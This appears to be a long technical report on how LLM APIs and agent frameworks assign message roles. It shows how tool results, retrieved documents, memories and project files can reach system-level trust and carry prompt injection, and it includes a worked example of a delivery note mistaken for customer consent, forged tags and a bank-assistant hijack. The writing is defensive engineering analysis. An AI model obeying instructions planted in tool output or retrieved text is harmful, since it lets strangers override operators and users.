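In 2026 Anthropic introduced a way to add system instructions at the end of a conversation without using tags. The application appends a message with the system role, and Claude treats it as coming from the operator. This message takes precedence over users' messages, earlier system messages, and the system field at the top. Everything before it stays the same, so the cache remains valid.

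An earlier version of Anthropic's *Mid-conversation system messages* described the feature as limited to Claude Opus 4.8, with no support for two system messages in a row. Anthropic has since added support for newer models, including Claude Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, and now treats consecutive system messages as a single section. The feature was not available on Amazon Bedrock at first, but AWS's *Mid-conversation system messages* now describes how to use it there.

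Anthropic restricts where these messages can go. A system message with content must follow either a user turn or an assistant turn that ends with the result of a tool that Anthropic runs. It must also come right before an assistant turn or at the end of the list. It cannot be the first entry or come between a tool call and its result. Anthropic returns an error if the application breaks these rules.

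Another addition, still in beta, is a `clear_at` field that lets the application make a system message expire when the next user message arrives, even if that message contains only tool results. The expired message stays in the list that the application sends, so the cache still matches, but the model no longer receives its text. A harness can therefore repeat a reminder after each round of tool results without old copies accumulating. Because `clear_at` is a field in the request, the author of a web page cannot set it.

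System messages can also change which tools the model may call, which makes permission to write them more valuable. Another beta feature lets an application offer a tool, withdraw it, or define a new one partway through a session. For tools on an outside server, the server's address and access token stay in a separate part of the request, and a system message can refer to the server only by name.

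The new interface still depends on the application to put the right text in the system role. Anthropic tells developers not to put tool output, retrieved documents or web content directly into a system message. The placement rules don't enforce this advice because they only restrict where the message can appear.

Anthropic's design also puts system messages back into the message list, where Vercel now excludes them by default. To send one through that list in version 7 of the AI SDK, a developer must set `allowSystemInMessages` to `true`, and the setting applies to the whole list. To do this safely, the server should remove any system entries that came from the browser before adding its own. An application that calls Anthropic directly should do the same.

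Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 can ignore a trusted message even when it has the correct role. If a system message comes directly after a tool result, these models can treat it as untrusted text. Anthropic attributes this to the models' training to resist prompt injection in tool results. A developer who tests a reminder only on Opus 5.5 could find that it has no effect on Haiku 5.5.

### User messages relayed at the system level

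Anthropic recommends one use of the new interface that deliberately raises the trust level of text. While an agent works, its user may type a follow-up, such as a request to also update the changelog. If the application sends this as an ordinary user message, the model can treat it as a new request that replaces the current task. For most models, Anthropic recommends that the application relay the user's words in a system message after the next tool result, so that Claude adds the request to its current work.

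This is an escalation in He and colleagues' terms, but also a workaround with a documented purpose. To limit the risk, Anthropic says the system message should report what the user wrote rather than issue it as a command, and the application should relay only its own end user's words, never third-party content.

The remaining risk depends on the application. A programmer who runs a coding agent on their own computer is often both user and operator, so they gain little from having their follow-ups sent at the system level. A customer of a shop's chatbot is not its operator, but a follow-up that contradicts the shop's rules would arrive at the same level as those rules, separated from them only by the wording that attributes it to the user. A follow-up may also contain pasted text that someone else wrote, which would reach the system level too.

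An application can relay a follow-up without raising its privilege level. For Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, Anthropic advises putting the user's words in a text block after the last tool result, within the same user message, and putting the harness's own notices in a separate system message. Vercel uses the user level for every model. In version 7 of the SDK, developers can send messages to a running agent through an experimental feature called steering. According to Vercel's *ToolLoopAgent*, the SDK adds these as user messages after the current step and its tool calls finish.

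## Tool results relabelled to suit a model provider

Model providers don't all accept the same message roles, and some restrict the order of messages. A request that breaks these rules fails, and a developer can sometimes clear the error by relabelling a message. In *Gemini API returns an error when trying to pass tool call results*, a post on Google's developer forum, vaeho described calling an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash through OpenAI's programming library. The request failed with error 400 when the application returned a tool result under the `tool` role, but it worked when vaeho sent the result under the `user` role instead.

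This workaround raises tool output to the user's privilege level. The message format in OpenAI's library uses the role to separate tool results from what the user types, so the model received the result as if the user had written it.

The change may also have been unnecessary. The only person who replied had sent a function result to the same model under the `tool` role without an error. The error message mentioned "an invalid argument" without identifying it, and vaeho did not post the full request, so something else in the request may have caused the error. A developer whose request succeeds after changing the role has little reason to look for another cause.

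### Gemini's user role for function results

Google's own message format also gives function results the user role. In *Function call response should not have a user role*, beetroit complained that this confused the model and made it reply to itself. Someone replied that the role preserves the conversation's context, and that the model treats any message with this role as user input, even if it comes from a function. The thread doesn't identify this person as a Google employee, so the explanation may not be Google's.

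In the examples in Google's *Function calling with the Gemini API*, the application returns the result in a user message, but inside a part of type `functionResponse`, with the function's name and the ID of the call. This type keeps the result at the tool level, as Anthropic's tool-result blocks do, unless the developer pastes the result in as plain text.

The type may not be enough for every model. Later in beetroit's thread, another developer described a Gemini model that called several functions at once. The application returned the results under the user role because the `tool` role caused an error. According to the model's reasoning summary, "the user has confirmed that this task has been completed". The model then called the same functions again each time the results came back.

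This is a single report, and the developer doesn't say whether the results were in `functionResponse` parts. The mistake could still be serious in an agent whose system prompt requires the user's confirmation before a risky action. If the model treats a tool result as that confirmation, only an enforcement layer can stop the action.

### One exchange in three formats

Suppose that a shop's assistant can change delivery dates. A short exchange has four messages:

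1. The shop's system prompt tells the model to change a delivery only if the customer agrees.
2. The customer asks when their parcel will arrive.
3. The model calls a tool, `get_delivery`, to look up the order.
4. The tool returns the delivery company's record. The parcel is due on Thursday, and the driver has added a note that Friday would be better and to go ahead with the change.

The table shows how a harness might label each text in the next request to the model.

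| Text | Result as a tool message | Result as a user message | Everything in one string |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The shop's rule | System role | System role | Part of a user message |
| The customer's question | User role | User role | Part of the same message |
| The model's call | Assistant role, with a call ID | Assistant role, with a call ID | Part of the same message |
| The delivery record | Tool role, with the same call ID | User role, no call ID | Part of the same message |

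When the note arrives as a tool message, the model can tell that it came from the delivery record and which call produced it. The customer hasn't agreed to anything, so the model should give the Thursday date and perhaps ask whether Friday would suit them.

When the record is sent as a user message, its role no longer distinguishes it from a second message by the customer. The model can mistake the driver's note for the customer's agreement and, if it follows the shop's rule, may change the date. The call also appears to have no result, so the model may repeat it. Ye and colleagues' experiments suggest that the model might still infer the source from the style of the text, but a note in everyday English could easily have come from a customer.

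With everything in one string, the model can't use roles to tell the four texts apart. The shop's rule, which ranked higher, and the delivery record, which ranked lower, are now both at the user level. Developers who flatten a conversation this way usually mark its parts with headings or tags. For example, the OpenAI forum thread *O1 models do not support 'system' role in chat completion?* includes code that does this for several of OpenAI's early reasoning models. The code puts the word "System" before the operator's instructions, adds the chat history in XML, and wraps the user's question in a tag. These marks help the model find each part, but the driver could forge them as easily as a web page could forge Antigravity's tags.

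Before the model reads a list of messages, software converts it into one sequence of tokens, with special markers for the roles, as a post in *Ollama model registry provides wrong chat template* explains. According to Google's *Gemma 4 Prompt Formatting*, Gemma 4's markers are tokens that Google has reserved for this purpose. If the software never produces them from the content of a message, a driver cannot create one by typing. But a heading added by a developer is ordinary text, which a driver could also type.

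### Conversions between providers

Most conversions from one provider's format to another do no harm. The order of authority gives a simple test. Let L be a text's trust level before the conversion and L′ its level afterwards. For any two texts *a* and *b*, a harmless conversion satisfies:

L(a) < L(b) ⇒ L′(a) < L′(b)

Relabelling tool results as user messages fails this test, because tool output and the user's text end up at the same level.

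A change to Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK), an open-source framework for building agents, relabels tool results but keeps them at the tool privilege level. jfrometa88 (2026), in *fix: use tool_responses role for gemma4 models in LiteLLM integration*, found that Gemma 4 didn't recognise the `tool` role when it ran on Ollama, a program for running models on one's own computer. The model called the same tool endlessly without giving an answer. The fix uses the role `tool_responses` for models with "gemma4" in their name and `tool` for all others.

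The fix had to cover two functions. One builds the tool results, and the other looks for tool calls without results and adds a placeholder error for each. The second function checked only for the `tool` role, so it treated results labelled `tool_responses` as missing and added errors, which kept the loop going. Google merged the complete fix on 18 May 2026.

The Gemini model looped when tool results were labelled as user messages, but Gemma 4 also looped when they were labelled as tool results, so looping alone isn't good evidence that a model has mistaken tool output for the user's words. The reasoning summary in beetroit's thread is more direct evidence, though it comes from one conversation.

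The code editor Zed used to send tool output to models running on Ollama as user text. Zed stored tool results inside user messages and marked them by type, but the code that prepared requests for Ollama kept the user role and turned the content into plain text. It also left out the model's own tool calls. A commit by marius851000, in *ollama*, corrected both faults. The new code sends each result as a separate tool message with the tool's name. The stated purpose was to let models see the input of the commands they had run. The commit mentions the user role but no security concern, and it doesn't explain why the earlier code worked as it did.

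The same problem arises when LiteLLM, a library that connects applications to many providers, converts Anthropic's format to OpenAI's Responses format. According to LiteLLM's *v1/messages → /responses Parameter Mapping*, the library turns each tool-result block into a separate item outside any message. This conversion is harmless because the item is still typed as a tool result.

The broadest relabelling is in smolagents, Hugging Face's library for building agents, where the class for Amazon Bedrock converts every role to `user` by default. Hugging Face's *Models* documentation for version 1.26.0 gives the purpose as "to enable using all the Bedrock models". Developers can supply their own mapping, but those who keep the default send the system prompt, the user's request, the model's earlier replies and any tool output at the same privilege level.

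Under OpenAI's 2025 rules, a later message overrides a conflicting earlier one at the same level. A model following those rules would therefore put an instruction from a web page it had just read ahead of the operator's standing instructions. Bedrock's models come from several companies with their own rules, but no rule based on roles can separate messages that all have the same role. The default also removes this distinction for models that support a system role, because others don't. Mapping roles separately for each model would avoid that.

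Another Smolagents option flattens a message's structured content into plain text. When developers use the library with LiteLLM, the option is on by default for models whose names start with "ollama", "groq" or "cerebras". Flattening doesn't affect a tool result's authority if the message's role identifies it as a tool result. But in Anthropic's and Gemini's formats, only the content type identifies it, so flattening would make the result look like user text.

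### Models without a system role or tool calling

A model without a system role has no separate place for the operator's instructions. Gemma models before Gemma 4 support only user and model turns, and Google's *Gemma formatting and system instructions* directs developers to put system-level instructions in the user's turn.

LangChain, a framework for building applications on language models, added a similar conversion when Gemini's chat models on Google's Vertex AI platform didn't support system messages. Thallam and Friis, in *langchain_google_vertexai[patch]: Add support for SystemMessage for Gemini chat model*, put the system message at the start of the first user message, but only if the developer enabled this. LiteLLM's code has included a comparable function that applies when a developer declares that a model doesn't support system messages.

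These conversions lower the operator's instructions to the user's level and don't raise anything to a higher one. Developers had little choice when a model had no role above the user's, and LangChain's option at least required them to choose the conversion knowingly. Gemma 4 has a system role, so it no longer needs the workaround.

The loss is easier to miss when a model supports system messages only in certain places. Latitude's *System messages must be at the beginning of the conversation* explains that, for Google's models, the prompt development platform keeps the first system message but turns any later ones into user messages. A spending limit added in a system message halfway through a conversation would then have only the user's authority.

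A proposal for Drupal, a website management system, would have lowered the operator's instructions even further. In *The role system, is not supported by Gemini Provider*, schuh reported that a translation feature failed because Drupal's Gemini module rejected the `system` role, and suggested changing the role to `model`. The instructions would then look like the model's own earlier messages, which have no authority under OpenAI's definitions, so the operator would rank below the user.

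Sometimes the developer can make the interface accept the role instead of relabelling the message. vLLM, a program for serving models, has an interface that imitates Anthropic's, which returned error 400 for system messages inside the conversation. A pull request by Yanakiev cleared the error by extracting and converting those messages. A reviewer asked whether vLLM could add `system` to the roles it accepts, since later code appeared able to handle it. That would also clear the error, without changing any message's authority or position.

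Some models also lack tool calling, so developers have to imitate it in text. *Integrating MedGemma with LangChain Challenges and Solutions* describes a plan to do this for MedGemma, a medical version of Gemma. The prompt would describe the tools, the model would write its calls between special markers, and the developers' code would parse them. OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, has a general converter for this purpose. According to a comment in *fn call converter*, a copy of that code, the converter is meant to let agents that depend on function calling use models without it.

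If a model has only user and model turns, tool output must go in one of them, and neither identifies it as untrusted. Quoting the output, as OpenAI advises, helps only if the model distinguishes quoted text from the rest of the turn, so strict permission rules and sandboxes are more important with such a model.

HyperAgents, a research project from Meta, mixed text of different trust levels in single messages. Ryuketsukami (2026) reported in *Tool output produces invalid JSON via f-string interpolation* that the code put the prompt describing the tools at the start of every message, including those that returned tool results. The prompt took up about 500 to 800 tokens, so repeating it over 40 tool calls would waste 20,000 to 32,000. No single trust level is correct for the combined message, because the tool level would deprive the project's instructions of their authority, while any higher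 level would give the tool output authority it shouldn't have.

Ryuketsukami opened a pull request to send the prompt once and add a separate parameter for system messages, mainly to save tokens and keep roles distinct. Ryuketsukami also asked the maintainers whether they had repeated the prompt as a deliberate reminder or by oversight. The pull request is still open and they haven't answered there, so their motive is unknown.

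### Alternating turns

Some interfaces require user and assistant messages to alternate. GitLab's *Duo Chat error causes subsequent chat to fail due to consecutive Assistant* records that after one kind of error in the company's chat assistant, the history contained several assistant messages in a row, and requests to Claude failed from then on. henrywang0314, in *Conversation Role Alternation Error with Gemma-3-12b-it Model*, encountered the same restriction when one agent tried to hand a conversation to another.

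Adding an empty message is a simple repair. sxjeru (2025) did this for the chat application LobeChat in *Multiple deepseek-reasoner request errors*, because DeepSeek's reasoning model rejected consecutive messages from the same role. LobeChat merged the change on 1 February 2025. In *Support model APIs that require strict alternating user-assistant roles*, ekzhu (2025) proposed that AutoGen, Microsoft's agent framework, insert an empty user message between consecutive assistant messages.

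An empty message contains no instruction, so it doesn't give any text extra authority. If a harness instead filled the gap with something it already had, such as an error report from a tool, the whole report would have the user's authority, including any parts that came from a file or a website.

Harnesses also add text when a tool call has no result, for example because the user interrupted it. CloudWeGo's *middleware patchtoolcalls* describes a component that finds such calls before each request and inserts placeholder messages. This preserves privilege separation if the placeholder stays at the tool level and contains only the harness's own text. The placeholder must also be accurate, since a false error helped keep Gemma 4 in its loop.

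Another repair merges neighbouring messages that have the same role. *Dangerous assistant turn merging with Gemini* describes an application built with LiveKit, a framework for voice agents. Its developers inserted current session information as assistant messages near the end of the context, which kept prompt caching effective. When they switched to Gemini 3 Flash, LiveKit's Google plugin merged these messages with the model's own replies. The model then occasionally repeated the inserted information to users, especially after errors in tool calls. The developers blamed the merging, which may have left the model unable to distinguish the application's notes from its own earlier replies.

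Merging passes the test for order because every text keeps its level, but it removes the boundary between texts from different sources. This does more damage if the harness has already turned a tool result into a user message. Merging can then join that result to the user's request, and nothing in the finished message shows where one ends and the other begins. A harness can avoid this by keeping tool results as a separate type until it builds the request to the provider, and by merging only texts from the same source.

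## Retrieved documents and memories placed in the system prompt

Many applications search a store of documents or past conversations before they call the model, and paste the results into the prompt. Because the application's own code runs the search, the text isn't a tool result and has no preset role, so the developer has to choose one. Several official examples put it in the system prompt, where it has the operator's authority no matter who wrote it.

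Documents usually reach the prompt through retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a technique that lets a model answer from material outside its training data. Software splits the documents into short passages and converts each one into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. When a user asks a question, the application converts it in the same way, finds the passages with the most similar embeddings, and gives them to the model along with the question. In a May 2026 tutorial, LangChain split a blog post of about 43,000 characters into 66 passages, and its search tool returned the two closest matches for each query.

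Agent memory does the same for information from earlier sessions. Microsoft's *autogen_core.memory*, the reference for AutoGen's memory classes, defines a memory as a store of data that can "enrich or modify the model context". A model often decides what to store. Mem0's *Python SDK Quickstart* shows the open-source memory library turning a user's greeting into the record "Name is Alex. Enjoys basketball and gaming." Nobody checks such a record before the application uses it unless the developer adds a review step. A memory store therefore contains text from users, and perhaps from files and web pages they discussed with the agent.

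### Why a template is the quickest way to a demonstration

A chat request already contains a system prompt and a user message. To add retrieval, the developer only has to leave a slot in the system prompt and fill it before each call:

system prompt = fixed instructions + retrieved text

A search tool takes more work than placing retrieved text in the system prompt. The developer has to define the tool, describe its arguments, run the agent loop, and return each result with the right call ID. The model has to support tool calling, and it runs at least twice, once to write the search query and once to answer.

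LangChain's tutorial presented both designs and recommended the single call for simple queries. A single call is faster, and the application always searches, whereas a model with a search tool may skip a search it needs or run one it doesn't. However, the tool lets the model write its own queries and search several times.

These are good reasons to search before calling the model, but they don't explain why the application puts the results in the system prompt. It could put the same passages in a user message and still make only one call.

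Short examples also suit the aims of introductory documentation. Mem0's *Quickstart Template* tells the company's writers that quick starts are "the fastest path to first success" and should use the minimum viable setup, but it has no rule about message roles.

### Three placements in LangChain's tutorial

LangChain's May 2026 tutorial showed developers three ways to give a model passages from a blog post, each at a different trust level. In the agent design, the search tool returned the passages as a tool message. The single-call design put them directly after the operator's instructions by ending the system message with `f"\n\n{docs_content}"`. A variant of the single-call design appended them to the user's question instead, which lowered them from the system level to the user level. LangChain offered this variant to developers who wanted access to the documents' metadata, such as their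 web addresses, and didn't mention the change in trust level.

In all three versions, the prompt told the model to treat the passages as data and ignore any instructions in them. LangChain warned that such measures can fail and gave an example that involved no attacker. The blog post describes a JSON response format used by Auto-GPT, an early agent, and a model that retrieves this passage may answer in JSON. In sample output from LangChain's June 2026 JavaScript tutorial, a retrieved passage begins with "System message:" because the post quotes another agent's instructions. The search tool returned that passage as a tool result, but the tutorial's single-call design "injects retrieved context into the system prompt", so the quoted instructions could appear inside a real system message.

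By October 2026, LangChain had rewritten the Python tutorial without the single-call design. The new search tool saves each passage to a file and returns only the file paths. Subagents then read the files and report to the main agent. LangChain now warns that no prompt or delimiter can fully prevent injection. It says the new design is meant to keep the main agent's context clean, so the passages' lower trust level may be a by-product. Applications built from the earlier version will keep placing retrieved passages in the system prompt until someone changes their code.

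### Memories in AutoGen and Mem0

AutoGen's simplest memory class, `ListMemory`, updates the context "by adding all memories as a SystemMessage". Every stored memory, relevant or not, therefore enters the context at the system level each time the agent runs, until someone removes it.

This can cause trouble even if nobody attacks the application. In Microsoft's example, the stored memory is that the user prefers formal language. If the user later asks for casual language, a model that obeys the hierarchy might follow the memory instead, because its place in the system prompt ranks it above the user's request.

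In AutoGen, each memory class defines how it updates the context, and other developers have, like Microsoft, chosen to put recalled text in the system message. Mubit's *AutoGen Integration* describes an adapter that adds recalled text as a system message before each turn. AG2's framework grew out of AutoGen, and its documentation page *RAG* describes adding information to an agent's system message as the typical form of retrieval. AG2 now only maintains that version of its framework.

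Mem0's quick start for version 2.2.1, from September 2026, also puts memories in the system prompt. The example function finds the three most relevant memories and ends the system prompt with `User Memories:\n{memories_str}`. The quick start for version 0.1.69, from March 2025, had the same function. Elsewhere, Mem0 leaves the placement to developers. Its Python documentation stops after the search returns a result, and in the quick start for its hosted service, Mem0 tells developers to pass memories to the model "as context" without naming a role.

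After each answer, the example function sends the whole conversation back to Mem0 for storage, including the assistant's reply and the system prompt with the old memories. Since April 2026, Mem0 has given equal weight to storing information from an agent's own messages. An assistant message has no authority under OpenAI's rules, but a fact from one can return in a later session as part of the system prompt. If the agent can browse the web, that fact may have come from an untrusted page. Mem0's new method also adds memories without overwriting old ones, so a false memory can remain after a correct one arrives.

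A 2025 example in Vercel's *Mem0 Provider* went further and passed the memories as the entire system prompt (`system: memories`). Vercel later decided to reject system messages in the conversation, but that would not catch this case, because the memories are in a separate field that the AI SDK treats as trusted.

### Provider guidance and Zep's change of advice

Zep, which sells a memory service for agents, has reversed its advice on where developers should put its context block, the text it assembles from a user's stored information. In August 2025, Zep's *Using Memory* told developers to put the block in the system prompt. By November 2026, *Retrieving context* told them to keep it out of system and developer messages, because the block can contain text from users, documents and tools, and a privileged message would give that text higher priority.

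Zep bases its current advice partly on model providers' guidance. According to Zep's *Memory security best practices*, OpenAI tells developers not to put untrusted variables in developer messages. A variable is a part of the prompt that the application fills in at run time. A slot for retrieved text is therefore an untrusted variable unless the developer can trust everything the search might return.

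The providers differ on where the text should go instead. Zep recommends these placements:

| Provider | Text retrieved before the model runs | Text the model requested through a tool |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | User message | Function output or tool message |
| Anthropic | User message that identifies the text as data, but only if a tool call isn't practical | `tool_result` block |
| Google | Ordinary user content | `functionResponse` part |

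OpenAI's *Prompt engineering* suggests marking context data with Markdown and XML tags in developer messages as well as user messages. This is compatible with the rule on untrusted variables if the data in the developer message is trusted. Under the October 2025 Model Spec, tagged text has no authority in any message, so putting tags around a slot in the system prompt should in principle remove the risk. But LangChain's single-call example separated the passages from the instructions with only a blank line, and Mem0's example uses a plain heading. A document could also contain forged tags, as in Antigravity.

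Zep's advice on AutoGen shows how an older design can remain in use after a new rule is introduced. In Zep's *AutoGen integration*, the memory classes still add text to a system message, and Zep restricts them to trusted, "application-authored" content. The accompanying example breaks this condition by storing a message from a user called Alice, who gives her name and mentions her love of hiking. Zep describes the example as suitable for a closed deployment in which all stored content is trusted, but a developer who copied it into a public chatbot would put every user's words in the system prompt. Zep gives the same warning for Microsoft Agent Framework, where its package can add retrieved content to the model's instructions.

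### Returning document text as a tool result

Tiptap makes a text editor for web applications, and its AI Toolkit gives models tools for reading and editing users' documents. According to Tiptap's *Security recommendations*, the toolkit returns a document's content as a tool result and never includes it in the system prompt. Tiptap adds that "tool results can still influence an AI model", so an attack through a malicious document could still succeed.

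For applications that need further protection, Tiptap recommends checking tool output for signs of prompt injection before the model reads it, and requiring the user's approval before any destructive or consequential action. For example, the toolkit can record the model's edits as tracked changes for the user to accept or reject.

In *Untrusted Context Belongs in a Tool Call*, Petkov recommends putting all outside content in tool results, including text the model never requested. The application would present that text as if the agent had fetched it. ChatBotKit, the agent platform Petkov is building, does this. Petkov cites the bank Bunq, whose assistant a security firm hijacked through a transaction description. Petkov blames the way the description entered the prompt, but doesn't present Bunq's code or a captured request, so the description's message role is unknown.

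Zep advises against made-up tool results because Anthropic's guidance concerns third-party content in the results of real tool calls. Neither Zep nor Petkov reports testing whether models treat real and made-up results differently. Petkov's method puts the text at the lowest trust level without the delay of a second model call. But the harness has to invent an assistant message requesting the search, which leaves a false record. Anyone who later investigates the agent's behaviour, or any automatic reviewer that relies on the transcript, could mistake the request for the model's own decision.

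Voice agents often can't wait for a second call, so for them Zep accepts putting the retrieved text in a user message that labels it as data. Zep considers this weaker than a real tool result with Claude, because Anthropic says Claude treats tool results with the most scepticism.

### What CodeQL can find

Developers can look for some misplaced text before they release an application by using CodeQL, GitHub's tool for finding security faults in source code without running the program. GitHub's *System prompt injection* documents a CodeQL query for JavaScript that raises an alert when user-controlled data can reach a system prompt or a tool description. GitHub includes the query in its standard set for code scanning and rates its precision as high.

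The CodeQL query traces data from a source (the user's input) to a sink (the privileged part of the prompt), so it can report a fault whether or not the agent has dangerous tools.

In GitHub's first example, the source is a value in a web request that gives the assistant a persona to adopt. The server adds the persona to the system prompt after the words "Act as a". GitHub says the developer can fix this by moving the persona to a user message or by accepting only values from a fixed list, such as pirate, teacher and poet. With a fixed list, the user can still affect the system prompt but can't write any of its text.

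Tool descriptions count as a sink because the model uses them to decide when and how to call a tool. GitHub's second example inserts a topic from the web request into the description of a lookup tool. The corrected code lists three permitted topics in the description, rejects any other topic when the tool runs, and puts the user's question in a user message.

GitHub links the query to CWE-1427, "Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting", in the Common Weakness Enumeration, MITRE's public catalogue of software flaws. That weakness is broader than the query, since untrusted input can also mislead a model when it arrives in a user message or a tool result. An application can therefore still have the weakness after a developer clears every alert from the query.

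The largest gap is probably text that passes through a database. Suppose an application stores something a user says on Monday, then retrieves it on Friday and adds it to the system prompt. To detect this, CodeQL would have to connect a write in one request to a read in another, perhaps in a different program. GitHub doesn't specify whether a database read counts as user-controlled data. If database reads don't count, the query would miss a JavaScript version of Mem0's quick start, where memories come from a store. It could also miss LangChain's single-call design, where the user's question determines which passages the application retrieves but their text comes from elsewhere.

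GitHub's recommended repair, which moves the text to a user message, assumes that the user wrote it. This is true of a persona in a web request, so a user message gives the persona the right trust level. A retrieved web page comes from a stranger, and a user message would give it more authority than a tool result has. The move would still satisfy the query, which checks whether text reaches the system prompt.

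Any check of this kind also has to recognise the function that sends the prompt, so it could miss the fault if the application uses an unfamiliar library. Analysing an application's source code also cannot reveal that a separate gateway changes the roles later. Tracking data while the agent runs could cover more of these cases, provided the application stores each text's origin with it.

### When the system prompt is a suitable place

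Developers have three main reasons to put retrieved text in the system prompt: models may follow it more closely, the provider may be able to cache it, and the operator may already trust the documents.

Making a model follow retrieved text more closely helps if the text contains rules that the operator wants it to obey, such as a shop's refund policy. In *The Compliance Gap*, models followed instructions less often when the instructions were in a tool result. But most retrieved text supplies facts, and a model can use a fact without treating its author as an authority. The operator can put the instruction to answer from the retrieved passages in the system prompt and the passages in a message with less authority. The examples from LangChain, Microsoft and Mem0 include no test of whether the system role makes answers more accurate. If the system role does make models follow retrieved text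 more closely, they will also follow any instructions a stranger has put in that text more closely.

Caching often favours a different position. Let S be the fixed instructions, H the earlier conversation, R the retrieved text, q a question and a an answer. If the application searches again for each question, two successive requests look like this with the retrieved text in the system prompt:

First request: S, R₁, H, q₁

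Second request: S, R₂, H, q₁, a₁, q₂

The requests differ immediately after S, so the provider has to process the rest again. Zep recommends placing the retrieved text just before the latest question and removing the previous block:

First request: S, H, R₁, q₁

Second request: S, H, q₁, a₁, R₂, q₂

Now the provider can reuse its work on both S and H. As the conversation grows, H becomes longer and the saving increases.

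By contrast, a fixed document, such as a handbook that the application includes in every request, is easy to cache when it is placed near the start. For GPT-6.2 and later, OpenAI's *Prompt guidance* tells developers to put reusable instructions in a developer message at the start of the input, because OpenAI now adds the separate instructions field after the input. Caching doesn't require the system role, though, so a handbook in an opening user message could benefit too.

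Trust in the documents is the best of the three reasons, and it depends on who can write to the store. Let W be everyone whose text could end up there, including the authors of any web pages or emails that the application saves. Placement is safe in this respect if:

level of the slot ≤ lowest level of any writer in W

The system prompt is a suitable place for retrieved documents if only the operator's staff write them and those staff have the authority to set the assistant's rules. If customers can add text, the highest suitable level is the user level, and only for the customer who wrote the text. If the documents include even one imported web page, the highest suitable level is the tool level for any slot that might receive that page.

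Internal documents don't automatically pass this test. Zep's *Defending Agent Memory Against Poisoning* lists support tickets, emails and records in a shared workspace among the inputs an attacker might control. A company could regard all of these as internal. LangChain's documentation, which its new tutorial uses as the document collection, has a link for readers to edit it on GitHub, so its trustworthiness depends on how carefully the maintainers review proposed changes.

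Content that passes the test can still be false. An outdated refund policy in the system prompt will mislead the model even if a trusted employee wrote it. A false fact in a tool result can cause a wrong answer without containing any instruction, so a lower trust level doesn't help there. For actions such as payments, Zep recommends that the application look up the account number in an authoritative system and never copy it from memory.

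To apply the test to a mixed store, the application needs a record of where each text came from. Zep lets developers attach a source and a review status to the data they add, and copies both to the facts it derives from that data. Developers can then limit a search to approved material. But Zep doesn't copy these labels from ordinary conversation messages, so developers who want to filter messages by source have to add them through a separate function, `graph.add`.

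## Twelve coding agents and the text they load at system level

When a coding agent starts, its harness may also automatically load instruction files from the project, the user's settings, descriptions of add-ons, a list of file names and recent commit messages. The harness gives each of these a role. Across twelve agents, Li and colleagues verified 282 context sources whose content someone could change, and 183 of them (64.9%) reached the model at system level.

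### How a planted marker shows a source's role

A language model can search a large code base quickly, but it may report a context source that doesn't exist or get a source's role wrong. Li and colleagues therefore built CORA, a tool that uses a model to propose sources and ordinary code to confirm them.

To propose sources, CORA gives the harness's source code to Codex, running GPT-5.5. The model identifies where the program starts, which part of a request corresponds to which role, and every place from which the harness might load text. CORA counts each place as a separate source. For example, a CLAUDE.md file in the user's home folder and another in the project folder are two sources, because the first applies to all the user's projects and the second to only one.

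CORA then checks each proposed source by experiment:

1. It adds code to the harness that records every request to the model provider, and builds the result in an isolated container.
2. A model writes a recipe for setting up the source, such as creating a file, changing a setting or adding a skill.
3. An ordinary program follows the recipe and plants a random string, the marker, in the source. The model that wrote the recipe never sees the marker.
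4. CORA starts the agent, usually with a prompt as simple as "hello", and captures the request.
5. The program searches the request for the marker and notes the role of the message that contains it.

If a marker planted in CLAUDE.md appears in a user message, the agent loads the file at user level, even if the model's analysis of the code indicated otherwise. The marker is a random string, so it is very unlikely to appear there for any other reason.

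To find a source's scope, CORA launches the agent twice in the same project and once in a different folder. A marker that appears in all three launches comes from a source that applies wherever the user runs the agent. If the marker appears only in the two project launches, the source applies only to that project. If it appears only in the first launch, or changes later, the source lasts for a single session.

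The model proposed 463 sources. CORA excluded 161, such as instructions built into the harness, because nobody could put arbitrary text in them. It failed to set up another 20, which left 282. Li and colleagues reviewed the 161 by hand and judged that CORA should have kept five.

They also spent 40 hours listing the context sources of Codex and Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent for the terminal, by hand. They compared this list with the model's proposals using two standard measures:

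precision = real sources proposed ÷ all sources proposed

recall = listed sources proposed ÷ all sources on the list

For Codex, the model proposed 28 of the 30 listed sources and no false ones (100% precision, 93% recall). For Gemini CLI, it proposed 38 of the 42 listed sources and one false one (97% precision, 91% recall). Because the model missed some sources, the totals are probably slightly too low. The other ten agents have no such check, though the markers would reveal a false source in any of them.

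Eleven of the twelve agents are open source. The twelfth is Claude Code, and Li and colleagues recovered the code of its version 2.1.88 from a source map in the package that Anthropic distributes. A source map is a file that links published code to its original source.

### The counts for each agent

| Agent | Verified sources | System | User | Assistant | Tool |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
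| OpenClaw | 41 | 33 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Goose | 29 | 23 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Gemini CLI | 27 | 17 | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| Pi-mono | 26 | 21 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| OpenCode | 25 | 9 | 10 | 0 | 6 |
| Hermes Agent | 24 | 15 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Cline | 22 | 9 | 11 | 1 | 1 |
| Codex | 20 | 12 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Qwen Code | 20 | 13 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Kimi CLI | 17 | 11 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Aider | 16 | 9 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Claude Code | 15 | 11 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
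| Total | 282 | 183 | 60 | 9 | 30 |

The system column appears to include developer messages, which have the same trust level here. System is the largest group in ten of the agents, and user is the largest in Cline and OpenCode. OpenClaw has the most sources, but the system share would still be 62% without it.

A zero in the tool column means that none of the sources CORA verified for that agent arrived as tool output. The agent may still deliver other sources that way.

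Configuration files account for 97 of the sources. Another 79 come from add-ons, such as skills, subagents and servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting tools to agents. Instruction and memory files account for 68, and environment information, such as the date or project state, accounts for 38.

### The same kind of file at different trust levels

Many projects include a file called AGENTS.md that tells coding agents how to build the software, which tests to run and what style to follow. Some agents look for a file with their own name instead, such as CLAUDE.md or QWEN.md. These files all serve the same purpose, but agents load them at different trust levels. Codex and Claude Code load them as user text, while Cline, Kimi CLI, OpenCode, OpenClaw, Pi-mono, Qwen Code, Goose and Hermes Agent load them at system level.

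OpenAI's 2025 clarification of its Model Spec offers a third possibility, which is to leave the file as tool output with implicit authority.

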